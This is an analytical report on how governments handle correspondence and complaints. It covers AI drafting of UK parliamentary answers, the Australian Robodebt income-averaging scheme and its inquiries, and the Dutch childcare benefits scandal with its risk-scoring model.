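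A mistake by the Commons tool should do limited harm, because a clerk who suspects a duplicate contacts the MP, who can point out that "obtained" does not mean "requested". But MPs usually withdraw questions that clerks identify as duplicates, so some may give up a question they were entitled to ask. Clerks also query a smaller share of questions than before, down from a historical 25% to 15% in the last session and 6% in this one. Nick Beech of the Table Office called this a conscious choice in the face of rising volumes.

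The Foreign Office's planned grouping tool could do more harm, because a wrong match there results in a published answer. Michael Wheeler, a member of the Procedure Committee, told Campbell on 24 June that MPs had complained of answers that missed their question when a department grouped it with others. Campbell replied that grouping is no excuse for failing to address a specific inquiry. Software could help departments meet that standard if it highlighted the words that differ between the questions and showed the date of the old answer. An official on the policy team could then confirm that the facts had not changed.

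### Is AI behind the rise in questions?

Departments want to group questions because there are so many of them. The Hansard Society found that MPs submitted an average of 296 written questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 604 in the second half of 2025. In Ireland, legislators had asked over 41,000 questions by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025, according to Burne (2026) in *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked*.

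Ministers suspect that AI is partly responsible. Malhotra said a press release can bring many questions almost instantly, but admitted that "you cannot say for sure" that AI wrote them. Campbell called AI one possible reason.

The Hansard Society lists AI as one of seven possible causes and does not try to measure its effect. Others include larger MPs' offices, an easier online system and websites that rank MPs by the number of questions they ask. MPs also tabled 80% more early day motions (short statements of opinion that MPs can sign) per sitting day in late 2025 than the 2010–24 average. AI can write those too, but MPs may just be campaigning more.

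Poor answers are another possible cause of the rise. If they were driving it, follow-up questions that begin "Pursuant to the answer of" should make up a growing share of the total. Their share was 5.4% in the second half of 2024, 7.9% in the next six months and 6.8% in the six months after that, which the Hansard Society considers broadly stable. But because the total grew so much, the number of these follow-ups rose from about 17 per sitting day to about 41. Some MPs probably also ask follow-up questions without using that phrase, and the figures don't include those.

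The Procedure Committee (2026) reported in September that the government spent £17.7 million answering 80,810 written parliamentary questions in 2025, an average of £219 each. There is currently no limit on how many questions an MP can submit online during a recess, and the committee wants to introduce one. MPs submitted almost 6,500 questions in the summer recess of 2026, and seven MPs submitted more than half of them, according to *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (Self, 2026). The proposed limit for that recess would have been 70 per MP, so those seven could have submitted at most 490 in total instead of more than 3,000.

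The government accepted the proposal in November. Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, accused it of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny" when many questions already go unanswered. He has a point, because tighter limits would affect MPs outside Labour more. In late 2025, Labour MPs who used the system asked 34 questions each on average, and other MPs asked 124. But a limit of 70 over a summer would not trouble most MPs, and some legislatures are much stricter. In Canada, for example, a member can have only four written questions waiting for an answer at once.

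### Responsibility for an answer that AI helped to write

The committee welcomed AI for speeding up the processing of questions in the Table Office and in government. MPs who use it to draft questions and ministers who use it to draft answers must "retain full responsibility for the content". The committee also recommended a public dashboard, updated monthly, on how well each department answers. If the dashboard measures only timeliness, the reply about the lobbying firm could count as a success.

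A minister who approves an answer at one in the morning without checking where it came from is fully responsible for it, but she may have learned nothing about the problem the MP was raising. Campbell told the Procedure Committee that sign-off can be "a fairly swift process of trusting your office", but that he expects ministers to ask what the source is. When he was a Home Office minister, he made sure he saw every answer before it went out, though there were far fewer then.

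Ireland has a stricter rule. Its departments say that civil servants can use certain AI tools but must not use them to generate answers to legislators' questions, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). The rule applies only to those who answer, and some Irish politicians are concerned that TDs (members of the Dáil, the lower house) use AI to write the questions, according to *Independent Ireland TD defends high number of PQs submitted as concerns raised* (The Irish Times, 2026). The same article reports that Ken O'Flynn, a TD who has defended the high number of questions he submits, argues that what matters is whether the information is accurate and the questions are legitimate.

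The Irish rule is easier for an official to understand than the British one, which allows AI drafts as long as somebody reviews them. It also requires an official to put the answer into words, and the official may notice while writing that the question is about something else. But the rule is hard to enforce, because a pasted paragraph looks much like a typed one. A ban on generating text also does nothing about old answers that officials copy or refer to. The March answer about Ruritania would still mislead the MP who asked in June, even if a person had written it.

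## Why complaints did not stop Robodebt

A complaint can lead a department to fix one person's case or to change the rule that caused the error. Correction here means doing both. Suppose a standard line with the wrong deadline reaches 1,000 people, and 50 complain. The department can apologise to all 50 and give them more time. But the other 950 still have the wrong date, and the next person who asks will get it too unless somebody changes the line.

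Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It did not use a language model and was not designed to answer letters, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a government failing to correct a flawed system, because people challenged it through nearly every channel open to them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined why the scheme lasted more than four years despite these challenges.

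### How averaging invented income

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so claimants reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office had the total that each employer had paid a person in a year. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared the two sets of figures and found 866,857 possible overpayments across three tax years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

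The department asked people to go online and explain the difference. If someone did not reply, or agreed with the employer's total, software applied income averaging, which spread the total evenly over a period (often the one the employer had given) and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

Suppose a student works full-time from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and earns $1,600 a fortnight. In January she leaves her job to study, earns nothing for the rest of the tax year, and correctly claims a benefit of $400 a fortnight. For simplicity, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $400 in a fortnight, and that her employer's return covers the whole year.

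| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | $1,600 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | None | $400 |
| Benefit due on her real income | None | $400 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | She did not claim | $200 |

Her pay for the year is $20,800, which averages $800 over 26 fortnights. On that basis she appears to have been overpaid $200 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $2,600, or $2,860 with the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, when in fact she owes nothing. Averaging also halves her income for the months when she worked, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefit then.

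Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Students' earnings are especially likely to vary because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, made this point in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation.

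Before 2015, Human Services seldom used income averaging, and usually did so with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Under Robodebt, an averaged figure was enough by itself to raise a debt. In 2014, before Robodebt began, the department's own analysis had shown that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to *Summary of the report*, the Attorney-General's Department's digest of the Royal Commission's findings. That year the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, also had legal advice that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation.

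### What staff did in each phase

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists four successive programs that made up the scheme, and staff had a different role in each.

| Program | Began | What staff did | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual Compliance Intervention | July 2015 | Compliance officers worked through cases while the online system was being built | Far more common than before |
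| Online Compliance Intervention | July 2016 | Very little, because software calculated the debts and sent the notices | Automatic if the person supplied no other figures |
| Employment Income Confirmation | February 2017 | Staff carried out a manual step before any averaging, and growing numbers of them took calls | Paused for some cases until August 2017, then resumed |
| Check and Update Past Income | October 2018 | People reviewed their income on a new platform and could phone staff | Continued until November 2019 |

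The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the Online Compliance Intervention phase of Robodebt, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). The department therefore sent out debt notices based on wrong data without anyone reviewing them.

### Would a human in the loop have stopped it?

In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, Raymond Sun, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, summed up the inquiry's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". The Royal Commission did think removing people was a key factor in the harm. Before 2015, a compliance officer would have looked at the student's file, contacted her and, if necessary, used legal powers to get pay records from her employer, and one payslip from December would have settled the matter.

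People were involved in three of Robodebt's four phases, but income averaging was unlawful in all four. Its use rose sharply in 2015, while officers were still handling the cases. In 2017 the minister responsible, Alan Tudge, had staff carry out a manual step before the system averaged anyone's income, but averaging continued for nearly three more years.

The extra staff may have helped some people. About 80% of the first letters that Human Services sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, compared with about 52% in the Employment Income Confirmation phase. One plausible reason is that people who could speak to someone were better able to explain their earnings, though other parts of the process also changed. But the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of debts over the scheme's last three financial years. So of every 1,000 people who got a first letter in the later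 phase, roughly 520 ended up with a debt, including 270 to 340 whose debt was based on averaging.

Suppose an official reviews the student's debt. He checks that her employer reported $20,800, that $20,800 divided by 26 is $800, and that someone with an income of $800 should get $200. All three are correct, so he approves a debt she does not owe. To catch the error, he would need evidence from outside the calculation, such as her payslips, and permission to act on it. A Centrelink worker who spoke to a journalist in January 2017 alleged that officers were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence the person or the employer had already provided, according to extracts published by Self Employed Australia.

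An official who checks a drafted reply against a briefing pack has the same difficulty if the pack is wrong. An additional reviewer catches mistakes in applying a rule, but catches a mistaken rule only if they can question it and know whom to tell.

### Letters, calls and complaints

The student's best chance to challenge the debt came when the first letter arrived. But the letters did not explain the basis for the debts, so people could not tell whether a debt was wrong or unlawful, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. If her letter had included the line "income from 1 to 14 March: $800", she would have known at once that it was false. Because the letter gave only a total for the year, which was correct, she might well have concluded that she had made a reporting mistake.

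She also had to find proof. The scheme went back about five years, and nobody had told people at the time that they would need to keep their payslips. If she did nothing, whatever the reason, the department treated the employer's figure as correct. In the department's 2015 pilot of 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond when it tried to contact them. The Royal Commission concluded that the same response rate at full scale would produce averaged, and therefore probably inaccurate, debts in 60% of cases. Some people would not have received the letter, and others might have been too ill or frightened to deal with it.

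Many people did complain, especially in late 2016 and early 2017, and the number of complaints strained the department's complaints system. So many people also phoned that the plan to run nearly everything online failed. The department hired large numbers of temporary staff, and from 2018 it used labour-hire workers. Some staff told the Royal Commission that they felt they risked giving people wrong advice about their rights.

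A call or complaint could still help the person who made it, if they had payslips and reached someone who could use them. But each complaint was about a particular debt, so staff could close it by recalculating that debt while the software went on averaging everyone else's income. The Royal Commission later concluded that letting people challenge their own debts could do nothing about a failure of the whole system.

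Organisations could complain about the rule itself. In December 2016 Cassandra Goldie, head of the Australian Council of Social Service, a charity that speaks for people on low incomes, wrote to Tudge about averaging and about making people disprove debts. She also raised practical problems with the process, and Tudge dealt with some of them. The Royal Commission found that he did nothing about averaging or the burden of proof. Some of his changes probably made the system easier to use, and they also gave the government examples to cite when critics said it wasn't listening.

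### Colleen Taylor's warnings

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, noticed during the manual phase that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and then her director.

On 25 January 2017 Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department, told all staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew from her daily work that this was wrong and wrote to Campbell that there had been "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's concerns. The Canberra Times reported that Taylor retired in mid-2017, after her warnings that the government was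 "stealing" from vulnerable people went unheeded.

Taylor could describe the fault in the rule, which few people outside the department could do, and she told everyone from her supervisor to the head of the department. But the managers who heard her were under pressure to complete reviews and deliver savings. Throughout 2016 they reported record numbers of reviews in their briefings to the minister and left out the staff's concerns. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to respond to it. That would have helped in 2016, when the minister was not hearing about the problems, but it is less clear whether it would have helped in 2017, when Campbell had received Taylor's account by email.

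### Tribunal rulings that applied to one person

People could appeal against a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn government decisions, and some won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in one case that averaged tax data was not sufficient evidence of a debt. He set the debt aside and directed Human Services to recalculate it from the person's fortnightly pay records, which the department could get with its legal powers.

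A lawyer at Human Services reviewed the ruling and found no legal error or grounds for appeal. The department followed it in that case but kept averaging in others. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports numerous rulings against averaging.

Human Services argued that these rulings did not bind it because not all tribunal members agreed with them. But first-tier rulings were not public, and the department did not tell other members about them or about its decision not to appeal. A member who heard the student's case might never learn that a colleague had found the same calculation unlawful a month earlier. The disagreement the department cited was therefore partly due to its failure to tell members about earlier rulings.

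The Royal Commission was sceptical that the department's real motive for not appealing was consideration for people on low incomes, though not appealing can spare them a second hearing. It thought the department should in any case have given weight to the fact that the legality of a whole program was at stake. In 2018 Social Services dropped an appeal against another ruling after a lawyer noted that the appeal would make the question of illegality public.

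If the department had appealed and lost, a higher and more public ruling would have made averaging hard to defend. It accepted the rulings instead, so each loss affected only one debt. The Royal Commission recommended publishing significant first-instance rulings and bringing them to senior officials' attention. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better than they deal with the deeper causes of harm.

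### Public replies built from standard lines

Human Services answered critics in the media much as departments answer letters. In January 2017 officials drew up a script and talking points based on material they had already sent to the minister. The Royal Commission found that the department met criticism by repeating the same account, supported by "a set of talking points and standard lines". Nobody critically evaluated the lines' accuracy, because the people in charge of them mainly wanted to shut the criticism down.

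A common reply was that the department used averaging only as a "last resort". This was true only in that people could first supply other figures. It did not answer the criticism, because using an averaged figure last does not make it more accurate, and even as a last resort the law did not allow a debt to be based on averaging alone. Another reply falsely claimed that the department had not changed how it assessed income.

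Some replies were prepared so quickly that there was little time to check whether the criticism was right. When the Centrelink worker's allegations reached Tudge on 10 January 2017, he dictated comments for the journalist in less than 15 minutes. The comments did not address the allegation that the debts were incorrect. The department publicly dismissed the claims, although it was tacitly confirming some of them by introducing a manual check.

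The government also used the media against people who complained, sometimes by releasing information about them. The Royal Commission called Tudge's use of this information an abuse of power. This use of the media may have discouraged others from coming forward, which would have reduced the number of complaints but not the number of wrong debts.

The Royal Commission found that in 2019 a later minister, Stuart Robert, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Robert said that Cabinet ministers have a duty to defend government programs. The Commission accepted that he had to support the policy, but not that this required him to make false statements. Likewise, officials who draft replies can write a standard line defending a policy they dislike, but only if the line is true.

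### How officials misled the ombudsman

Australia's federal ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. This was probably the best chance to correct Robodebt, because he could look at the whole scheme and demand documents.

Officials from Social Services met the ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 legal advice. The department then asked one of the lawyers who had written that advice for another opinion, which found averaging acceptable as a last resort. The Royal Commission concluded that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

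In February the ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. The Royal Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, decided to withhold the 2014 advice. Human Services then gave the ombudsman a 2015 ministerial briefing that mentioned a need for new legislation, so his staff asked Social Services to explain. This time Social Services sent both pieces of advice, but it falsely claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process after the original advice. That claim gave the ombudsman's staff a reason to think the original advice no longer applied.

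In March the ombudsman sent the departments a draft of his report for comment, an ordinary practice that lets departments correct factual errors before publication. But Human Services officials treated the contents as negotiable, and there was no evidence that anyone in the ombudsman's office told them otherwise. The head of Social Services, Finn Pratt, signed a letter drafted by his staff that assured the ombudsman the scheme was lawful. Pratt had not been told about the 2014 advice, and he did not ask whether any advice existed. The ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight and published it as an appendix in April.

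Both departments then cited the report in defence of the scheme. A new minister, Michael Keenan, was told in his briefing that the ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. The Royal Commission thought a close reading of the report would have shown him that it contained no such endorsement. Officials had written the assurance themselves, and it came back to them and their minister as the view of an independent body.

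The ombudsman's office also made mistakes. It could have compelled officials to answer questions when their information was plainly incomplete and obtained its own legal advice, but it did neither. In 2019 the ombudsman removed a section on legality from a draft follow-up report after the new head of Human Services, Renée Leon, told him that the legal position was "not uncertain". The Royal Commission found that her statement was misleading and had no proper basis.

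### The court cases that ended it

Two claimants finally challenged averaging in court. Madeleine Masterton applied to the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and five days later the department recalculated her debt. Most people who complain want a recalculation, but the Royal Commission found that this one was also part of a strategy to keep the court from ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato brought a similar case in June, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling.

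The cases worked mainly because they forced the government to get serious legal advice. In March, government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects and recommended asking a more senior lawyer, possibly the Solicitor-General, about the scheme as a whole. Preparing and sending the request took five months. The Solicitor-General's opinion arrived on 24 September, but Robert did not learn of it until 29 October. On 19 November he announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income.

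That was 32 months after Carney's ruling. Litigation corrected what complaints, staff warnings, the tribunal and the ombudsman had not, but very few people can take a government to court over a debt of a few thousand dollars. Masterton and Amato could also have lost their chance if the government had managed to settle their cases on their individual facts.

### The 2026 corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which investigates corruption in the federal government. The Anti-Corruption Commission published its report, *Operation Myrtleford*, in March 2026 after an investigation involving more than 40 witnesses.

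It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Wilson had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee. The other four, including Campbell and former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

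The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors. It makes its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and it concluded that there was not enough admissible evidence to meet that standard. Some of the key evidence was admissions made during the investigation, which prosecutors cannot use. The rule is reasonable, since witnesses would otherwise have a strong reason to say as little as possible. But it meant that the Commission could establish what had happened without a criminal court ever considering it. In Bovens's terms, officials had to explain themselves and a forum judged them, but they did not face prosecution, one of the possible consequences.

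The same report states that the ombudsman found in 2017 that the scheme was operating lawfully, but the Royal Commission had criticised him for not examining its legality. The claim that he found it lawful may come from Pratt's letter, which was printed with the ombudsman's report. If so, the department's assurance was still being presented as an independent finding nine years later.

### Debts, refunds and compensation

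The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The refunds seem to be part of the A$1.751 billion, because unlawful debts totaled A$1.73 billion, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The government had budgeted for the scheme to save $4.772 billion, but the Royal Commission put the actual savings at about $406 million and the cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme at about $971 million, a net loss of $565 million. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after being caught up in the scheme, and was confident that there had been other deaths.

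In November 2020 the government settled a class action for $112 million. Lawyers later reopened that settlement because it did not account for what the Royal Commission uncovered. The two sides reached a further settlement in 2025, which a judge approved on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people will share $475 million, or $3,800 each on average, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). Legal and other costs bring the package to $548.5 million.

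SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The written-off debts and the two settlements add up to about that much, so most of it seems to be money the government should never have claimed.

The compensation payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be tax free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Someone who received a wrong debt in 2016 may therefore have waited ten years to be paid. Parliament passed a law in September to protect the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The company that funded the class action has gone to the appeals court over its own payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

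### What automated replies could repeat

Robodebt's software matched data and applied fixed rules. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission called it "extremely rigid" because it would keep doing the same thing until a person changed the rules. A language model is more flexible and may answer the same letter in two different ways. But when a drafting tool works from standard lines, a false line, much like a bad rule, reaches everyone whose letter matches it.

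Suppose Human Services had used such a tool in 2017. The student writes, "I earned nothing after January, so why do you think I earned $800 a fortnight?" The tool finds two passages in the briefing pack, one saying that averaging is a last resort and the other that the department's methods have not changed, and turns them into a courteous reply. An official checks that both statements are in the pack and sends the reply. The student receives a false answer even though every sentence has an approved source, and the tool can produce thousands more like it in a day.

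Automated sorting could also repeat Human Services' practice of handling complaints one at a time. A tool might label the student's letter "debt dispute", and a manager would see that debt disputes had doubled. The manager might hire more staff to close them, roughly as the department did when its phones were overwhelmed. The label would not show that most of the letters disputed the same calculation.

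With different instructions, the same software could report that 400 people this month had debts based on income attributed to weeks when they did not work. That count might have made a difference in 2016, when the minister's briefings left out staff concerns. By 2017 it would have added little, because ministers and senior officials already knew that averaging could produce wrong debts and kept using it.

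People in departments under heavy pressure to deliver savings caused much of what went wrong after that. They withheld legal advice from the ombudsman, dropped the appeal that might have exposed the scheme and gave the media information about people who complained. An automated reply tool would not have caused or prevented these actions, however accurate it was.

A wrong reply also usually does less damage than a wrong debt. Under Robodebt, the student could lose part of her benefit or tax refund even if she never answered a letter. Someone who gets a bad answer about school admissions loses time and may miss a deadline, but the department does not take their money. The risk is closest to Robodebt's when the reply refuses a payment, or when people read in it that a decision is correct and give up their right to challenge it.

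A department that uses drafting tools could record how often a complaint leads it to change a standard line, as well as how quickly it closes complaints. In 2017, Human Services could have closed every complaint on time without ever changing its standard line on income averaging.

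## Individual consideration and the Dutch childcare benefits inquiries

Suppose a mother asks a benefits office why she has to repay a whole year of childcare benefit. She explains that she was €100 short on the childcare bill because she lost wages while in hospital. A drafting tool finds the rule that parents must pay their full share, and an official sends her a polite and accurate explanation of it. The letter answers her question, but nobody has considered making an exception for her.

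Individual consideration means that someone with authority looks at a person's own facts and may depart from the usual outcome. An official who reads the mother's whole file but has no power to reach a different result does not give her individual consideration. It takes time, and two officials may treat similar people differently, so a department can reasonably keep it for cases where the usual outcome looks unfair. The department can give the mother individual consideration and still turn her down, as long as it was free to agree.

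The Dutch childcare benefit scheme operated for years without individual consideration, and tens of thousands of parents and children suffered as a result. Software selected claims for checking and people decided them, but no language model wrote letters. The case holds lessons for correspondence because the people deciding claims knew little about why they had received them and had little freedom in deciding them.

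### How a €100 shortfall became a €10,800 debt

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. Amnesty International's report on the childcare benefits scandal, *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), puts the government's share at up to 96% for parents with low incomes and about a third for those with high incomes. Parents pay the rest, which is called their own contribution. The benefits office, a branch of the tax authority, pays the benefit in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards.

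Suppose the mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the government covers 90% of it. She receives €10,800 and should pay the remaining €1,200 herself, but she pays only €1,100. The office could settle her claim in two ways.

| | Proportionate reading | All-or-nothing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Costs that count | €11,900, the amount paid | None, because she did not pay in full |
| Benefit due | €10,710 | €0 |
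| Amount she must repay | €90 | €10,800 |

The office used the all-or-nothing reading until late 2019. It could stop and reclaim the benefit if information was missing or a small part of the parents' own contribution was unpaid, according to a letter from the state secretary for finance (Tweede Kamer [lower house of parliament], *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2022). A missing signature on the childcare contract could be enough.

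The poorest parents, who were on the highest benefit rate of 96%, had the most to lose. If they fell €100 short on a €12,000 childcare bill, they would have to repay €11,520, compared with about €4,000 for a parent on the lowest rate.

Officials could also label a parent a fraudster, however small the mistake. If a parent with that label had to repay more than €3,000, the office automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking whether it was true. Parents with this finding could not pay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the office used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster. The mother in the example would exceed the threshold only because of the all-or-nothing reading.

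Sometimes the office had caused the shortfall itself. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, describes a family whose benefit the office suddenly stopped in 2014. The office then reclaimed that year's benefit because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, found that the family could not pay for September to December because the office had stopped the benefit.

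### What the risk model scored

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office used a risk classification model to decide which claims its staff should check by hand. According to an earlier letter from the state secretary, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the model scored every new or changed claim for childcare or rent benefit each month before the office paid out. Scores ran from 0 to 1 for the risk that a claim contained an error. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

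Developers trained the model on thousands of claims that staff had already found to be correct or incorrect. Training identified features that were more common among the incorrect claims, such as a long distance between home and daycare, and gave more weight to those that best separated the two groups. The results of new checks were added to the training data.

Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. From 2014 to 2019, they checked about 79,000 people the model had selected across both benefits.

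One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. A Dutch citizen with a second nationality counted as Dutch, and being a foreigner was never enough by itself to get a claim selected. The office included the indicator because staff found more mistakes in foreigners' claims, and because a criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

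The indicator gradually lost its predictive value, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. But the model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which showed how long they had been in the country. The state secretary did not acknowledge until April 2022 that this too could be linked to nationality.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated after a tip-off in April 2017. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found the nationality indicator unlawful and discriminatory. In November 2021 the authority fined the finance minister, who had accepted the findings, €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The fine covered the indicator, the storage of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, and the use of nationality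 to search for organised fraud.

Amnesty International goes further and calls the model racial profiling. The government replied that looking at citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept because the model raised people's scores for not being Dutch.

### What the official was told

The official who received a high-scoring claim was not told the score or the reason for it. The official's job was to compare the claim with the legal conditions and, if something looked wrong, ask the parent for documents.

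An official who could not see a score of 0.95 could not be swayed by it, but also could not ask about whatever had made the claim look risky. Suppose the model had picked out the mother mainly because her daycare centre was 15 kilometres from her home. An official who knew this could have asked her why, and she could have explained that the centre was next to her work. Without the reason, the official could only ask for general proof.

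Parents who asked what was wrong with their claim, or which documents were missing, often got no explanation. A 2021 letter in the Tweede Kamer papers admits that the office wrongly cut benefits when parents did not send documents or when it failed to record them properly, and that it lost evidence. Parents could therefore lose their benefit even if they had sent every document.

Checks also delayed payments. New applicants sometimes waited several months for their first payment. People who already received the benefit kept it but had to wait for any increase. Amnesty International writes that selection immediately suspended payments, which describes new applicants better than existing recipients.

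The model and the strict rule made each other's effects worse. A small contribution by parents to their childcare costs turned out to be a strong sign of error, and such contributions are typical of parents on low incomes, who receive the largest benefits and so had the most to repay. The office's later analysis confirmed that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. Low earners' larger benefits explain some of this, but the state secretary could not rule out bias. The office had evaluated the model's technical performance and yield over the years, but hardly looked at whom it selected until the end of 2019.

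### Group fraud investigations

Many of the most notorious cases began with a team of investigators rather than with the model. The tax authority set up the team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, in 2013 to look for people who organised benefit fraud. It often investigated childcare businesses, and the parents who used them became suspects too.

In September 2014 the office stopped paying childcare benefits to about 232 families who used the same childminding agency. It acted against the agency's customers as a group, so a parent's own conduct made little difference to whether she lost the money. The tax authority later conceded that it should have established whether the families were entitled to the benefit before it stopped paying.

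Nationality also played a part in the group searches. In one case, according to Amnesty International, an alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

The tax authority also kept a list of fraud signals, called FSV, with at least 244,273 people on it. Staff consulted it when deciding whether to penalize people with benefit debts. The data protection authority fined the ministry separately for this list, and €750,000 of that fine was for breaching the principle that personal data must be accurate, according to the Tweede Kamer.

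### 2017: the ombudsman and a legal warning

On 8 March 2017, the Dutch Council of State ruled on a childcare benefit case. According to questions from members of parliament, published by the Tweede Kamer, the ruling found that partial payment of the benefit was contrary to the law and to settled case law. After that, parents had little chance of getting a judge to reduce their debt in proportion to their mistake.

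Five days later Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the benefits office, advised in an internal memo that the office had acted culpably towards the families of the childminding agency and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not learn of the memo until 2020.

That August, the national ombudsman also concluded that the office had been disproportionately harsh in how it ended the families' payments, and recommended an apology and compensation (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, "no power play but fair play").

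On 8 September officials sent the state secretary a note, Belastingdienst's *Rapport Nationale ombudsman over gastouderopvang de juridische gevolgen van excuses aan burgers* (2017), on the legal consequences of apologising to citizens. Six days later the government answered questions about the stopped payments from Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat MP. According to the Tweede Kamer, the government said the approach had fitted "the political and social context of those years". It conceded that, with hindsight, the approach had not always had the desired result and that individual parents had been inconvenienced.

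The tax authority's formal reply to the ombudsman, Belastingdienst's *Uw rapport "Geen powerplay maar fair play"* (2017), followed in November. By April 2018 the ombudsman had to write again to ask about the apologies and how many objections and appeals the families had made (the reply is Belastingdienst's *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2018)). By the end of 2017, the tax authority had already heard from its own lawyer and from an independent investigator that it had treated these families badly. But the report concerned only 232 families, while the all-or-nothing reading applied to everyone who claimed.

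### Three later inquiries

In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, to find out what had gone wrong. It heard witnesses under oath and published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020. The committee concluded that parents had not stood a chance for years and that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the benefits office, as the government acknowledged in a letter five days later (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid*, 2020).

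Parents' routes to individual consideration had failed one after another. Objections went unanswered for long periods while the debts remained. Case files were incomplete, so a parent who went to court could not be sure the judge had seen all her documents. When parents asked for their own files in 2019, some received pages that officials had almost completely blacked out.

The committee was especially critical of the administrative courts, which had upheld the strict reading for years although the law did not compel it. According to Verfassungsblog (2021), a website on constitutional law, the Council of State changed course in October 2019 and began to consider whether a repayment was proportionate. The courts should have been the best safeguard, since judges are independent of the tax authority and look at one case at a time. But a judge who believes that the law allows only one outcome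 can give little weight to a parent's individual facts.

The committee also found that the tax authority's poor records and incomplete answers had left parliament badly informed. Palmen's memo was the most damaging example. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

Parliament then asked the Venice Commission, a group of legal experts who advise the Council of Europe, why checks and balances had worked so poorly. Its October 2021 opinion covered the legislature, the executive and the courts (Venice Commission, 2021). The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) reports that the Commission found serious and systemic failures to protect individuals, but also found that the mechanisms of the rule of law did eventually work.

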